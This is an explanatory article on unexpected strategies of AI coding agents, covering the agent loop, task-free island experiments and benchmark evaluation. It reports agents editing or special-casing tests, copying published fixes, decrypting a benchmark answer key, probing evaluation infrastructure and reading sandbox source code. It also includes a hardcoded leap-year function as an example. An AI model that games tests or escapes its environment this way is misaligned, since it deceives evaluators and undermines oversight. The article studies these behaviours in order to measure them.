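# Unplanned strategies and cooperation in AI coding agents, and how they are evaluated

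## What coding agents are, and what makes a strategy unexpected

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It issues a command to a computer, receives the result as text, and issues another command, until it judges the task complete. Companies sell coding agents for writing and repairing software, and people also use them for tax returns and personal notes. Because an agent can issue almost any command, it sometimes reaches its goal by a route that neither its makers nor its users expected. Some of these routes are welcome, while others break a rule or are mistakes.

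Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, grew out of a small, harmless example of an unexpected strategy. Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and built a prototype to learn how the company's programming interface worked. He gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, access to a shell, the program that runs typed commands, and asked what music he was listening to. As Cherny recalled in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Claude wrote a few lines of AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications, to query his music player. Cherny did not know AppleScript, and as an engineer he would not have thought of writing code to answer the question.

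### The agent loop

Two components produced that answer: the model, which generates text, and the harness, the software around the model that passes it tools, instructions, memory and limits. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how they interact in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. With Cherny's question as the input, the same loop would run like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the computer such as the current folder, and the user's question.
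2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, and the model generates a reply.
3. The reply contains either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Here the model requests a command that reads the current track from the music player.
4. The harness runs the command, in some products after asking the user's permission, and appends the output to the prompt.
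5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model. If the script failed, the error message is now part of the text, and the model can generate a corrected script.
6. The loop ends when the model replies with a message to the user and no further tool call.

One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the conversation each time it calls the model, and when the conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a condensed version.

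The harness can be very small. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a harness of roughly 100 lines and a shell as its only tool. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real reported bugs that agents must fix, it scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size. Most of an agent's ability to find a way to complete a task therefore comes from the model. The large commercial harnesses add safety controls, error recovery and cost management.

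A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Its transcript is the record of everything that happened, including messages, commands, results and, where available, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. A grader is the program or model that decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

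### Why a shell opens so many routes

Many agents have no shell. Their developers write a fixed list of tools, and the model can only choose among them. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) gives the example of a banking agent with four functions: read a balance, withdraw, deposit and transfer. If we ignore amounts and accounts, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sequences of five calls. But a developer only has to examine four functions to know what kinds of thing the agent can do, and can give each one a check that blocks prohibited transactions.

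A shell tool has no comparable list. Codex defines its shell tool as one that runs a command and returns its output, and the tool takes a command, a working folder and a time limit as inputs. The command may start any program on the machine, including one the model has just written. It may also install more software, so that the agent can do things at step fifty that it couldn't do at step one. A tool is open-ended if nobody can list its possible uses in advance.

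Developers have since put named tools back in. In Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It*, Cherny said that Claude Code had about a dozen by then. Barbaste and colleagues later counted 43. Named tools make individual actions easier to permit or forbid, but an agent that also has the shell can still take routes that no developer listed.

### Unexpected, self-directed, emergent

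An **unexpected strategy** is a way of pursuing the task that its designers neither specified nor foresaw, whether welcome or not. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such stories from an older field and defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. It also warns about hindsight bias, which leads people to overestimate how predictable a result was once they understand it. A claim that a strategy was unexpected is therefore strongest when someone wrote down the expectations before the run.

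A strategy does not have to be clever to count as unexpected. Ivanov and colleagues gave an agent a shell and the business software of a fictional company whose policy was to order only from American vendors. The database listed each vendor's country, but the agent's script ignored that field and selected vendors whose names contained words such as "American" or "Northern". No designer would have specified this method, which was also incorrect.

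An agent shows **self-directed behaviour** when it sets its own subgoals, methods or activities. In Cherny's case, Claude chose the method for a goal that Cherny set. An agent that starts a project without being given a task is more self-directed, because it also chooses the activity. Self-directed behaviour can be ordinary, since users expect a coding agent to choose which files to read.

**Emergent behaviour** is behaviour that nobody instructed or deliberately trained, including group behaviour that no single agent planned. Calling behaviour emergent is a claim about its causes, so it requires more evidence than the other two.

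### Four possible origins

A coding agent may behave in a certain way because people instructed it to, built the behaviour into the harness, or trained the model to produce it. It may also behave that way when people did none of these. It is often impossible to tell from a transcript alone which of the four happened.

To find out whether an agent was instructed to use a strategy, an investigator has to read the whole prompt, and the user may have typed only one line of it. Codex adds rules about permissions, tool descriptions and instruction files gathered from several places. If the prompt leaves doubt, an experiment can help. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five versions of the instructions for the same tasks. One invites the agent to exploit flaws in the grading, another makes passing the grader the only goal, a third is neutral, and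 the last two forbid exploits in milder and stronger terms. A behaviour that appears only under the invitation comes from the instruction, but one that persists under the prohibitions needs another explanation. Even the neutral version describes the exploits as things that models have done during training, which could be enough to suggest them to the agent. A clean baseline would leave that description out.

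Finding out what a harness contributes to an agent's behaviour requires reading its source code. Rombaut (2026) analysed 13 open-source harnesses in *Inside the Scaffold* and objects that studies of agents' actions usually skip the code that determines why the agents act as they do. In Codex, for example, the harness makes the agent stop during a long job, at a preset length, and summarise its work so far. To someone watching, the agent may seem to have invented a way to cope with limited memory. Cherny said in Latent Space's *Claude Code* that his team can build a behaviour into the model, into Claude Code, or into a wider workflow around it, and that it put summarising in Claude Code. A good check is to run the same model in a barer harness. If the behaviour disappears, the first harness probably supplied it.

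Training is the hardest origin of a strategy for outsiders to examine. The direct evidence is the developer's record of what it rewarded, or a comparison of the same model before and after a stage of training, with the prompt and harness unchanged, and few people outside the companies have either. Training still matters because some developers train models to delegate work, for instance, and an agent that then delegates did not come up with that strategy itself.

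Training also produces habits that nobody meant to teach. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training on a reward reinforces any behaviour that earns it, including behaviour that violates the reward's purpose. Such habits count as emergent because they were unintended, even though training caused them.

"None of these" is a conclusion by elimination, so it is only as reliable as the three searches before it. In the music anecdote, Cherny did not expect the strategy, but whether it was emergent is unknown. His question named no method, and a shell does not prescribe AppleScript, so neither the instruction nor the harness seems likely to be the source. But Anthropic had trained Claude to write code, and Cherny's account does not settle whether that training included questions of this kind. His recollections also differ on the order of events. On Latent Space, he placed the music experiments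 before he gave the prototype access to the terminal.

### Cheating, reward hacking and clever solutions

A strategy's origin does not determine whether it is acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives a working definition of cheating in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. An agent cheats when it does something "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" to reach the goal by a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution that the task should not permit. This definition concerns what the agent did and does not require an intent to deceive, so a model that misunderstood the rules can still cheat.

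Other evaluators decide what counts as cheating in their own tests, and the choice affects their results. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts.

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score itself is flawed, and the agent maximises it with behaviour that follows the scoring rules but is useless for the intended purpose. In the second, the score is reasonable, but the environment has a bug or omission that lets the agent bypass the challenge. Developers fix the first kind by changing what they reward and the second by changing the environment.

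Cheating means breaking a rule, while reward hacking means raising a score without serving its purpose. They often occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose an agent is told only to make the tests pass, and it writes a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. It has hacked the reward without breaking a stated rule. An agent that attacks a forbidden machine and gains nothing from it has cheated, or at least tried to, without hacking the reward.

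A legitimate clever solution serves the task's purpose and stays within the rules, but the task's designers did not think of it. The grader may still mark it as a failure. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a simulated flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's judgement, produced a better solution for the user. An airline might call the same loophole a workaround that its policy should never have allowed. Whether a solution is legitimate therefore depends partly on whose purpose counts, which cannot be determined from a transcript.

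Often there is no written rule to consult either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out that task descriptions tell an agent what to do but don't list every permitted or forbidden action, and that they leave more cases open when the environment has many tools and files.

Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a function, and the agent substitutes a method that no one on the team had considered. If the new function gives correct results on all valid inputs, this is a clever and acceptable solution. But if it is faster because it stores the answers to the benchmark's questions, that is reward hacking. Testing the function on new inputs will usually distinguish the two.

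Copying a published fix from the web is good engineering when a company needs its program repaired and the licence allows it, but it can be cheating in a test of ability. Test builders commonly take an old bug from a public project and reset the code to just before the repair, so the real fix already exists somewhere. *Coding or Cheating?* treats recovering that fix from the environment as reward hacking, because the agent is supposed to solve the problem by reasoning over the code. The submitted code may be flawless, but the score is then a misleading measure of the agent's skill. Whether the agent also cheated depends on what the task's rules or scope excluded.

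An agent that cannot make a program pass its tests may edit the test file to weaken them. This is reward hacking if the grader uses the weakened tests, and it is also cheating if the instructions prohibited changing them. But programmers also edit tests for good reasons, such as when a feature changes or a test contains an error. A reviewer therefore has to establish whether the edit was part of the job, whether the old test was right, and whether the agent told the user about the change.

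### Precedents in simulation

Researchers saw all of this in digital evolution long before language models could use a shell. Digital evolution scores programs or simulated creatures with an automatic fitness function, then copies the best performers with random changes. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in the field for stories of surprising results and published 32 of the 90 submissions. In 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten seconds, hoping for new ways of walking, but evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored candidates by the number of tests they passed. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, because the tests checked only that the output was not out of order. In another experiment, a candidate deleted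 the files holding the correct answers, after which the scoring code gave perfect scores to it and its peers. This resembles the edited test file, although the evolutionary process had no understanding of tests. Because the published stories were selected as the best, they show that such results recur across many laboratories, but not how often they occur.

In the stronger experiment, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them; seekers received the reverse. Neither team was rewarded for touching objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in,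 and by about 110 million, the hiders were locking the ramps away first. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies. The experiment is unusually good evidence of emergence because the researchers wrote the entire reward and saw the progression in three separate training runs. Fewer stages appeared when the playing area varied less.

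### What changed in real computer systems

The hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of games to find box-riding, and the skill was useless outside that simulator. A coding agent can use what its model has already learned to produce a new approach within a single run, as Claude did when Cherny asked about his music. That approach may work on any machine with similar software.

A coding agent's actions also have lasting effects. When an evolved program deleted the answer files, researchers lost an experiment and corrected their scoring code, but a coding agent with the same access can delete a company's records. Such access is now common. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate that 15 to 20% of projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had adopted coding agents to some extent.

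Someone has to build the boundary around a coding agent, whereas a simulator is limited by its own code. That boundary may cover less than users assume. For example, the sandbox in Codex restricts what commands can read, write and contact, but it applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

AISI saw an agent test such a boundary in a cybersecurity evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The agent wrote and ran code on an external service on the open internet to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert. It did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI judged that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

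## Agents left without a task

Some researchers have given agents no task, to see which activities they take up. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left coding agents on a simulated island for thirty hours. Cloos said in Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026) that the MIT team wanted as few constraints as possible, to see how such agents behave when nobody tells them what to do.

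The agents built towers, drew pictures with blocks and invented sports. Removing the file that described them as curious did not clearly change the range of activities. But other parts of the set-up still pushed them to keep going, so the experiment only partly separates the agents' own tendencies from the researchers' influence.

### The island

The main experiment used thirteen agents, each running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Each agent started alone, with the same files, on its own copy of the same island, which has no scoring system. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the tallest of which is called the Spire. New cubes appear if the rock hits something with enough force. The agents read a text listing of every object and its position, without images, and acted by sending one of six commands from the shell: move, jump, stop, pick up, place or throw.

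The researchers added software that kept the agents running. It opened each session with the word "Begin", and whenever an agent ended its turn, it replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour it cleared the conversation and restored the island to its starting state, which erased anything the agent had built. Only the agent's workspace persisted. This folder held one file for past events, another for knowledge and techniques, and any notes or programs the agent had added. Five minutes before each reset, the software sent the agent a reminder to update its files.

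The standing instructions named the agent Eko and described it as a being living in its world. A separate file, SOUL.md, described it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The team varied the model and these instructions in further runs.

| Model | Agents | Hours each | Disposition file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 30 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, shorter instructions | 5 | 30 | No |
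| GPT-5.5, in Codex | 5 | 30 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.6, in Kimi Code | 5 | 30 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 10 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 10 | Yes |

Each agent ran in a sandbox with no internet access. The team added the sandbox after agents in early runs read the island's source code, or found parallel runs and started interacting with them. Some also worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment, and wrote notes about what it might be testing. The main results therefore show what agents choose when these options are unavailable.

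### Labelling and counting activities

The researchers watched replays and listed recurring activities. They then used Claude Opus 4.7 as an LLM judge, which read the transcripts, divided each hour into consecutive spans of at least five minutes, and gave each span one label. The 25 activity labels fell into five groups: building, ground patterns, sports, climbing and experiments. Further categories covered work on files, rest and outages. In a separate analysis, the judge read each agent's final memory files and marked which activities and techniques the agent had recorded.

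Cloos and colleagues measured diversity by counting how many different activity labels each agent had accumulated by each point in its run, then averaging the counts across agents. Building a second tower, for example, did not raise an agent's count.

This measure is easy to compare across models, but it is coarse. One agent drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat, and the single label "drawing" covers them all. Bowling for five minutes also adds as much to the count as bowling for five hours. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed list limits how high the count can go. Labels taken from memory files also miss whatever an agent did not write down.

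### What the agents did

Within two hours, agent 9 had used the rock and some cubes as a step to jump onto the Spire. It then spelled its name with 31 cubes. After accidentally throwing the ring into the ocean, it built a heart out of blocks as a memorial. The next reset brought the ring back, and it later served as a basketball hoop. For the second half of its run, the agent laid out a different pattern on the ground every hour.

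The other runs went differently. Eight of the thirteen agents reached the Spire, and four built a tower of at least ten blocks. Agent 12 never stood on a raised platform. It had written in its knowledge file, under the tag "verified", that jumping was useless for climbing, and it spent most of its time making ground patterns. All thirteen agents ran the same model, so this difference need not reflect a different preference. The mistaken note, which the agent reread at the start of every session, may have been enough to cause it. The agents also ran separately, whereas agents that work together can make identical choices.

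Some agents set their own standards and enforced them. Agent 10 recorded fifty cycles of juggling two blocks, then noticed that all fifty had taken 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. Its program had been grabbing the blocks again just after releasing them. The agent cancelled the record, added a pause and completed ten real cycles.

Six agents discovered that a block goes much higher when thrown in the middle of a jump, which the researchers had not known was possible. Agent 1 had measured a standing throw at a height of 19.55 units, and a throw during a jump reached 32.24. It proposed that the block inherits some of the body's velocity and predicted that a throw made while falling would peak lower, which it did, at 16.27. The explanation was correct, since the island's code adds 35% of the body's velocity to the thrown object. Codex had introduced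 this rule when it wrote the code from the researchers' description. This unexpected strategy is unusually well documented because the designers could check the agent's explanation against the code.

The Codex and Kimi agents did much less. Only one of the five Codex agents recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded a ground pattern, and one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The Codex agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. These runs used a different harness as well as a different model, so they don't show which caused the difference.

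### Removing the disposition file

Five Opus 4.7 agents were run without SOUL.md to test whether agents had been varied and active because the file described them that way. Their instructions gave little more than the locations of their workspace and the island's interface. Their memory files showed no clear difference in the range of activities compared with the runs that included SOUL.md.

Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conversable Complexity* that researchers can claim an emergent phenomenon only if it survives changes to incidental details of the set-up. The wide range of activities passed one such test, since the disposition file does not seem to be necessary for it. The file does not seem to be sufficient either, because the Codex and Kimi agents had it and still did little.

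Cloos and colleagues conclude that the activities arose without a prompt to create, experiment or play. They do not claim to know the mechanism, but they argue that replaying memorised examples cannot fully explain the activities, because the agents learned facts about an unfamiliar world and later used them.

The control removed only some of the prompting, though. Those five agents still had the template for the knowledge file, which included instructions to mark hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them. Norelli told Infobae that Eko has a rather scientific attitude, but those instructions cover part of that. More runs with blank memory files would show how much the template contributes.

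The harness also helped keep the agents busy. The team added the hourly reset because agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops. Even with the reset, some agents answered the automatic message with a single full stop, several times in a row. The agents chose what to do during the thirty hours, but the finding that Eko did not simply wait depends partly on software that repeatedly interrupted idle agents.

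The comparison is also small, and it covers the range of activities, not how playful they were. A separate LLM judge catalogued 682 episodes of apparent play, such as inventing an unnecessary rule or acting out a make-believe scene. Runs with the disposition file averaged about 38 episodes for Opus, 15 for Codex and 22 for Kimi. The catalogue leaves out the five control runs, so removing the file could have made play rarer even if the same activity labels appeared. A cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted in UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, was impressed by the behaviour but said that the paper does not establish that the models are playing.

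The behaviour was self-directed with or without the file. Whether it was also emergent depends on how Anthropic trained Opus 4.7, which the experiment did not examine. Over the first ten hours, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Claude Haiku 4.5 on each of the researchers' four signs of play.

### Earlier agents told to do what they want

A year earlier, Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models with far more limited tools. The agents could store and search notes and message a human operator, but they couldn't run code. Szeider told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final response in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

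| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one project, o3 designed a search algorithm inspired by ant colonies and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the code, so it looked for bugs by reasoning through it. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong and redesigned the experiment. An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and then applied it to its own identity.

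Szeider interprets these patterns as stable tendencies of the models that most plausibly come from training on human text. The contrast between o3 and Opus is striking, but each model was run only three times. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0.2 or below for every model. Low temperatures tend to make repeated runs similar, although Grok 4's runs varied even at a temperature of zero.

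The set-up also encouraged introspection. The instructions told each agent that it existed in cycles and was designed for continuous exploration, and an agent with only notes and an operator has few subjects besides itself. The operator also influenced what the agents explored. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said that the study was observing what emerges when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then chose "emergence" as its first topic. Szeider ran no control experiment with the instructions removed or reworded.

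Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of Szeider's runs, whereas Opus 4.7 stacked blocks on the island. The comparison is imperfect because the model versions differ, but it suggests that the available tools and objects strongly affect what a model does without a task. What agents don't do may also depend on their environment. None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to persist beyond its session, but they had few means of reaching anything outside it. The early island agents had more access, and some explored beyond the island.

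Other experiments have made choosing a goal part of the procedure. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, added a step to the agent loop in which the agent generates its own task. They note that the implementation or the system prompt always constrains these goals. In AI Village, a long-running experiment, agents use computers and receive a new goal every week or so, but the organisers sometimes tell them to choose their own. The projects in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) ranged from generative art to news digests. When the organisers repeated the exercise that December, the agents began by documenting supposed computer bugs at length, according to AI Digest (2025). They turned to building tools after a person told them that most of the bugs were their own mistakes.

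### Tendencies without a measure of success

Running agents without a goal can show which activities a model favours in a given environment, how much its runs differ, and what changes when researchers alter the model, the tools or the instructions. Szeider suggests that such tendencies may reappear in ordinary use when an agent is idle, has an ambiguous task or is recovering from an error. This is plausible, but testing it would require observing the same models in those situations.

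Such an experiment cannot measure success, because success requires a standard set independently of what the agent does. An agent that draws butterflies for thirty hours has not failed at climbing if climbing was never its task. The agents do set their own goals, but they can revise or abandon them. Agent 10 made its juggling standard stricter, but another agent could have relaxed the same standard and declared that it had succeeded. A high diversity count does not measure success either, since nobody asked the agents for variety.

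Cloos and colleagues had to assign goals afterwards to measure the agents' ability. They gave the thirteen experienced Opus agents and thirteen newcomers one hour for each of four tasks. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, against 3.5 for the newcomers. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest tower, and two of the experienced agents did worse than every newcomer. Deleting notes from the agents' memory files affected their performance. Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire without its notes on throwing in mid-jump. Agent 7 built taller towers after the researchers deleted a false belief about stacking. The newcomers had no earlier experience of the island, so the comparison does not show whether thirty hours of free exploration teaches an agent more than thirty hours of assigned practice would.

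## Agents that find the answer to a test instead of solving it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader that scores each run. An agent with a shell can sometimes raise its score by finding the answer to a task instead of working it out. This is run-time contamination. In training contamination, an older problem, the model has already seen the answers during training. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, points out that run-time contamination can affect even a benchmark newer than the model, because the agent looks up the answer while it works.

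### Recovering a known fix

Benchmarks built from old bugs in public projects are especially vulnerable because the fixes are already published. In July 2026 Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, measured how often agents retrieved those fixes. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a set of such bugs. A second agent read each problem and the full transcript without seeing whether the run had passed. It judged that the first agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs.

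In 57% of all runs, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9% of runs, it found the fix in the project's version history, which came with the task and still contained later changes. One agent found a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the reference solution.

Sometimes an agent could tell from the software on its machine that a fix existed. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, was to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

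Cursor then built a stricter harness that replaced the project's history with a single snapshot of the code before each run and restored the history only for scoring. It also blocked network access, except to approved sites for installing software packages. Under this harness, scores fell by very different amounts.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
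| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

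Opus 4.8 apparently could have solved on its own most of the bugs for which it retrieved fixes. If the audited runs are the ones behind its score of 87.1%, the 63% with retrieved fixes account for about 55 points, yet closing the two channels lowered the score by only 14. Copying may account for slightly less than that drop, because the strict harness also blocks online documentation.

The size of the gap also depends on the instructions. Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor used copies of SWE-bench's task images from before the maintainers removed future history from them. Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, since it recommends benchmarks built from private code and has one of its own. But the largest drop in the study was for Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model.

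CAISI had found far less of this in late 2025, when it searched its older transcripts on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 solved two of 498 tasks after reading a newer version of the code, and four other models solved none that way. Jain likewise found that Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark. Newer models seem to look up fixes more often. However, the two studies used different tasks and detection methods, so their figures can't be compared to calculate a rate of increase.

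### Working out which test it is

BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its answer key is public but encrypted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two ways the company ran Claude Opus 4.6 on these questions. In one, a single agent searched the web. In the other, an orchestrator agent divided the work among sub-agents, which did all the searching and could run code.

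The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes two multi-agent tasks in which the model obtained the answer key. The agents began with ordinary searches, hundreds of which failed. In one case they had worked through about 30 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, in twelve languages. The question was so oddly specific that the model began to suspect it came from a test. It went through a list of known benchmarks, ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions, identified BrowseComp, and found and decrypted the answers. It then confirmed the answer with a normal search in one task and submitted it directly in the other.

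The model tried the same strategy in 16 more tasks and failed for technical reasons. In four cases it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply. Eighteen runs arrived at the idea independently, which suggests a stable tendency of the model under these conditions rather than chance.

The Decoder reports rates of 0.87% for the multi-agent configuration and 0.24% for the single agent. These match the 11 and 3 solutions, out of 1,266, that Anthropic's improved detection flagged as unintended. Only two of these solutions came from decrypting the answer key, so the rates also include other unintended solutions.

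Groups of agents may well be nearly four times as likely as single agents to find leaked answers, since they can run more searches. But the single-agent count could be too low, because it includes only solutions that Anthropic's earlier detection had missed. Anthropic also rechecked Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, and flagged 9 single-agent and 11 multi-agent solutions, a much smaller difference.

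The effect on the scores was small. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 multi-agent tasks. Opus 4.6 still got 8 of them right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single agent, Anthropic simply marked the three solutions wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Anthropic did not consider this unexpected strategy an alignment failure, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. Anthropic called it the first documented case of a model identifying and solving an evaluation without being told which one it faced. The company also said the case raises concerns about how far a model might go to complete a long and difficult task.

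### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Cursor and Anthropic both had to inspect transcripts to separate found answers from earned ones. An impossible task makes this unnecessary, because if no honest solution can pass, every pass reveals a shortcut. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, turned 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming puzzles from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench into impossible ones, as follows:

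1. They took a task with a written description and a set of tests.
2. They had a language model alter the tests to contradict the description. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected value. For example, the correct count of certain numbers between 10 and 20 was 2, and the altered test demanded 3. In the "conflicting" version, it added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that the same input had to give two different results.
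3. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the altered tests on the real fix and on an empty submission, and discarded any task that either one passed.
4. They told the agent to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to modify the tests.

A model's pass rate is therefore its cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles, which involve a single file.

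When Claude models cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, including code that recognised the test or gave different results for identical calls. These methods do not break the ban on editing tests, but they still violate the description.

Zhong and colleagues also changed the conditions one at a time. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced it from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from cheating in other ways.

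Letting agents flag a task for a human and end the run reduced cheating by OpenAI's models. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. In the standard set-up, the harness kept reporting failed tests and prompting the agent to try again, so some of the cheating probably happened because agents had no accepted way to give up.

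Newer models still take these shortcuts. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's hacking rate on a set of impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% when it was instructed not to hack. The corresponding rates for Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

A high cheating rate on impossible tasks is hard to translate into a risk in ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) objects that many of the recorded cheats are corrections to a wrong test, which a user might want if the instructions had not forbidden them. The instructions did forbid them, so the edits show that the agents broke an explicit rule, but they are weaker evidence about whether an agent would fake a solution to a problem it could solve. Pass rates also leave out agents that tried to cheat and failed. Evaluators sometimes set impossible tasks by mistake, as AISI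 did in its misconfigured cybersecurity test, or include them among other tasks, as in ExploitGym, discussed later with OpenAI's agents.

### What a held-out test catches

For solvable tasks, a common check is the held-out test, a test that the agent never sees. Suppose a user asks for a function that says whether a year is a leap year. The rule is that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years, which must be divisible by 400. The agent can see three tests: 2000 is a leap year, 2023 is not, and 2024 is. It could write this:

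```python
def is_leap(year):
    answers = {2000: True, 2023: False, 2024: True}
    return answers.get(year, False)
```

The function looks up the three years and returns "no" for any other year. It passes every visible test without containing any rule about leap years. The evaluator now runs three held-out tests, which check that 1900 and 2019 are not leap years and that 2028 is. The table compares this function with three others that an agent might have written.

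| What the function does | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Correct for all years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the three answers | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 (fails 2028) | No |
| Checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 (fails 1900) | No |
| Accepts years divisible by 4 but not by 100, and stores 2000 as an exception | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | No (fails 2400) |
| Applies the full rule, copied from a website | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Yes |

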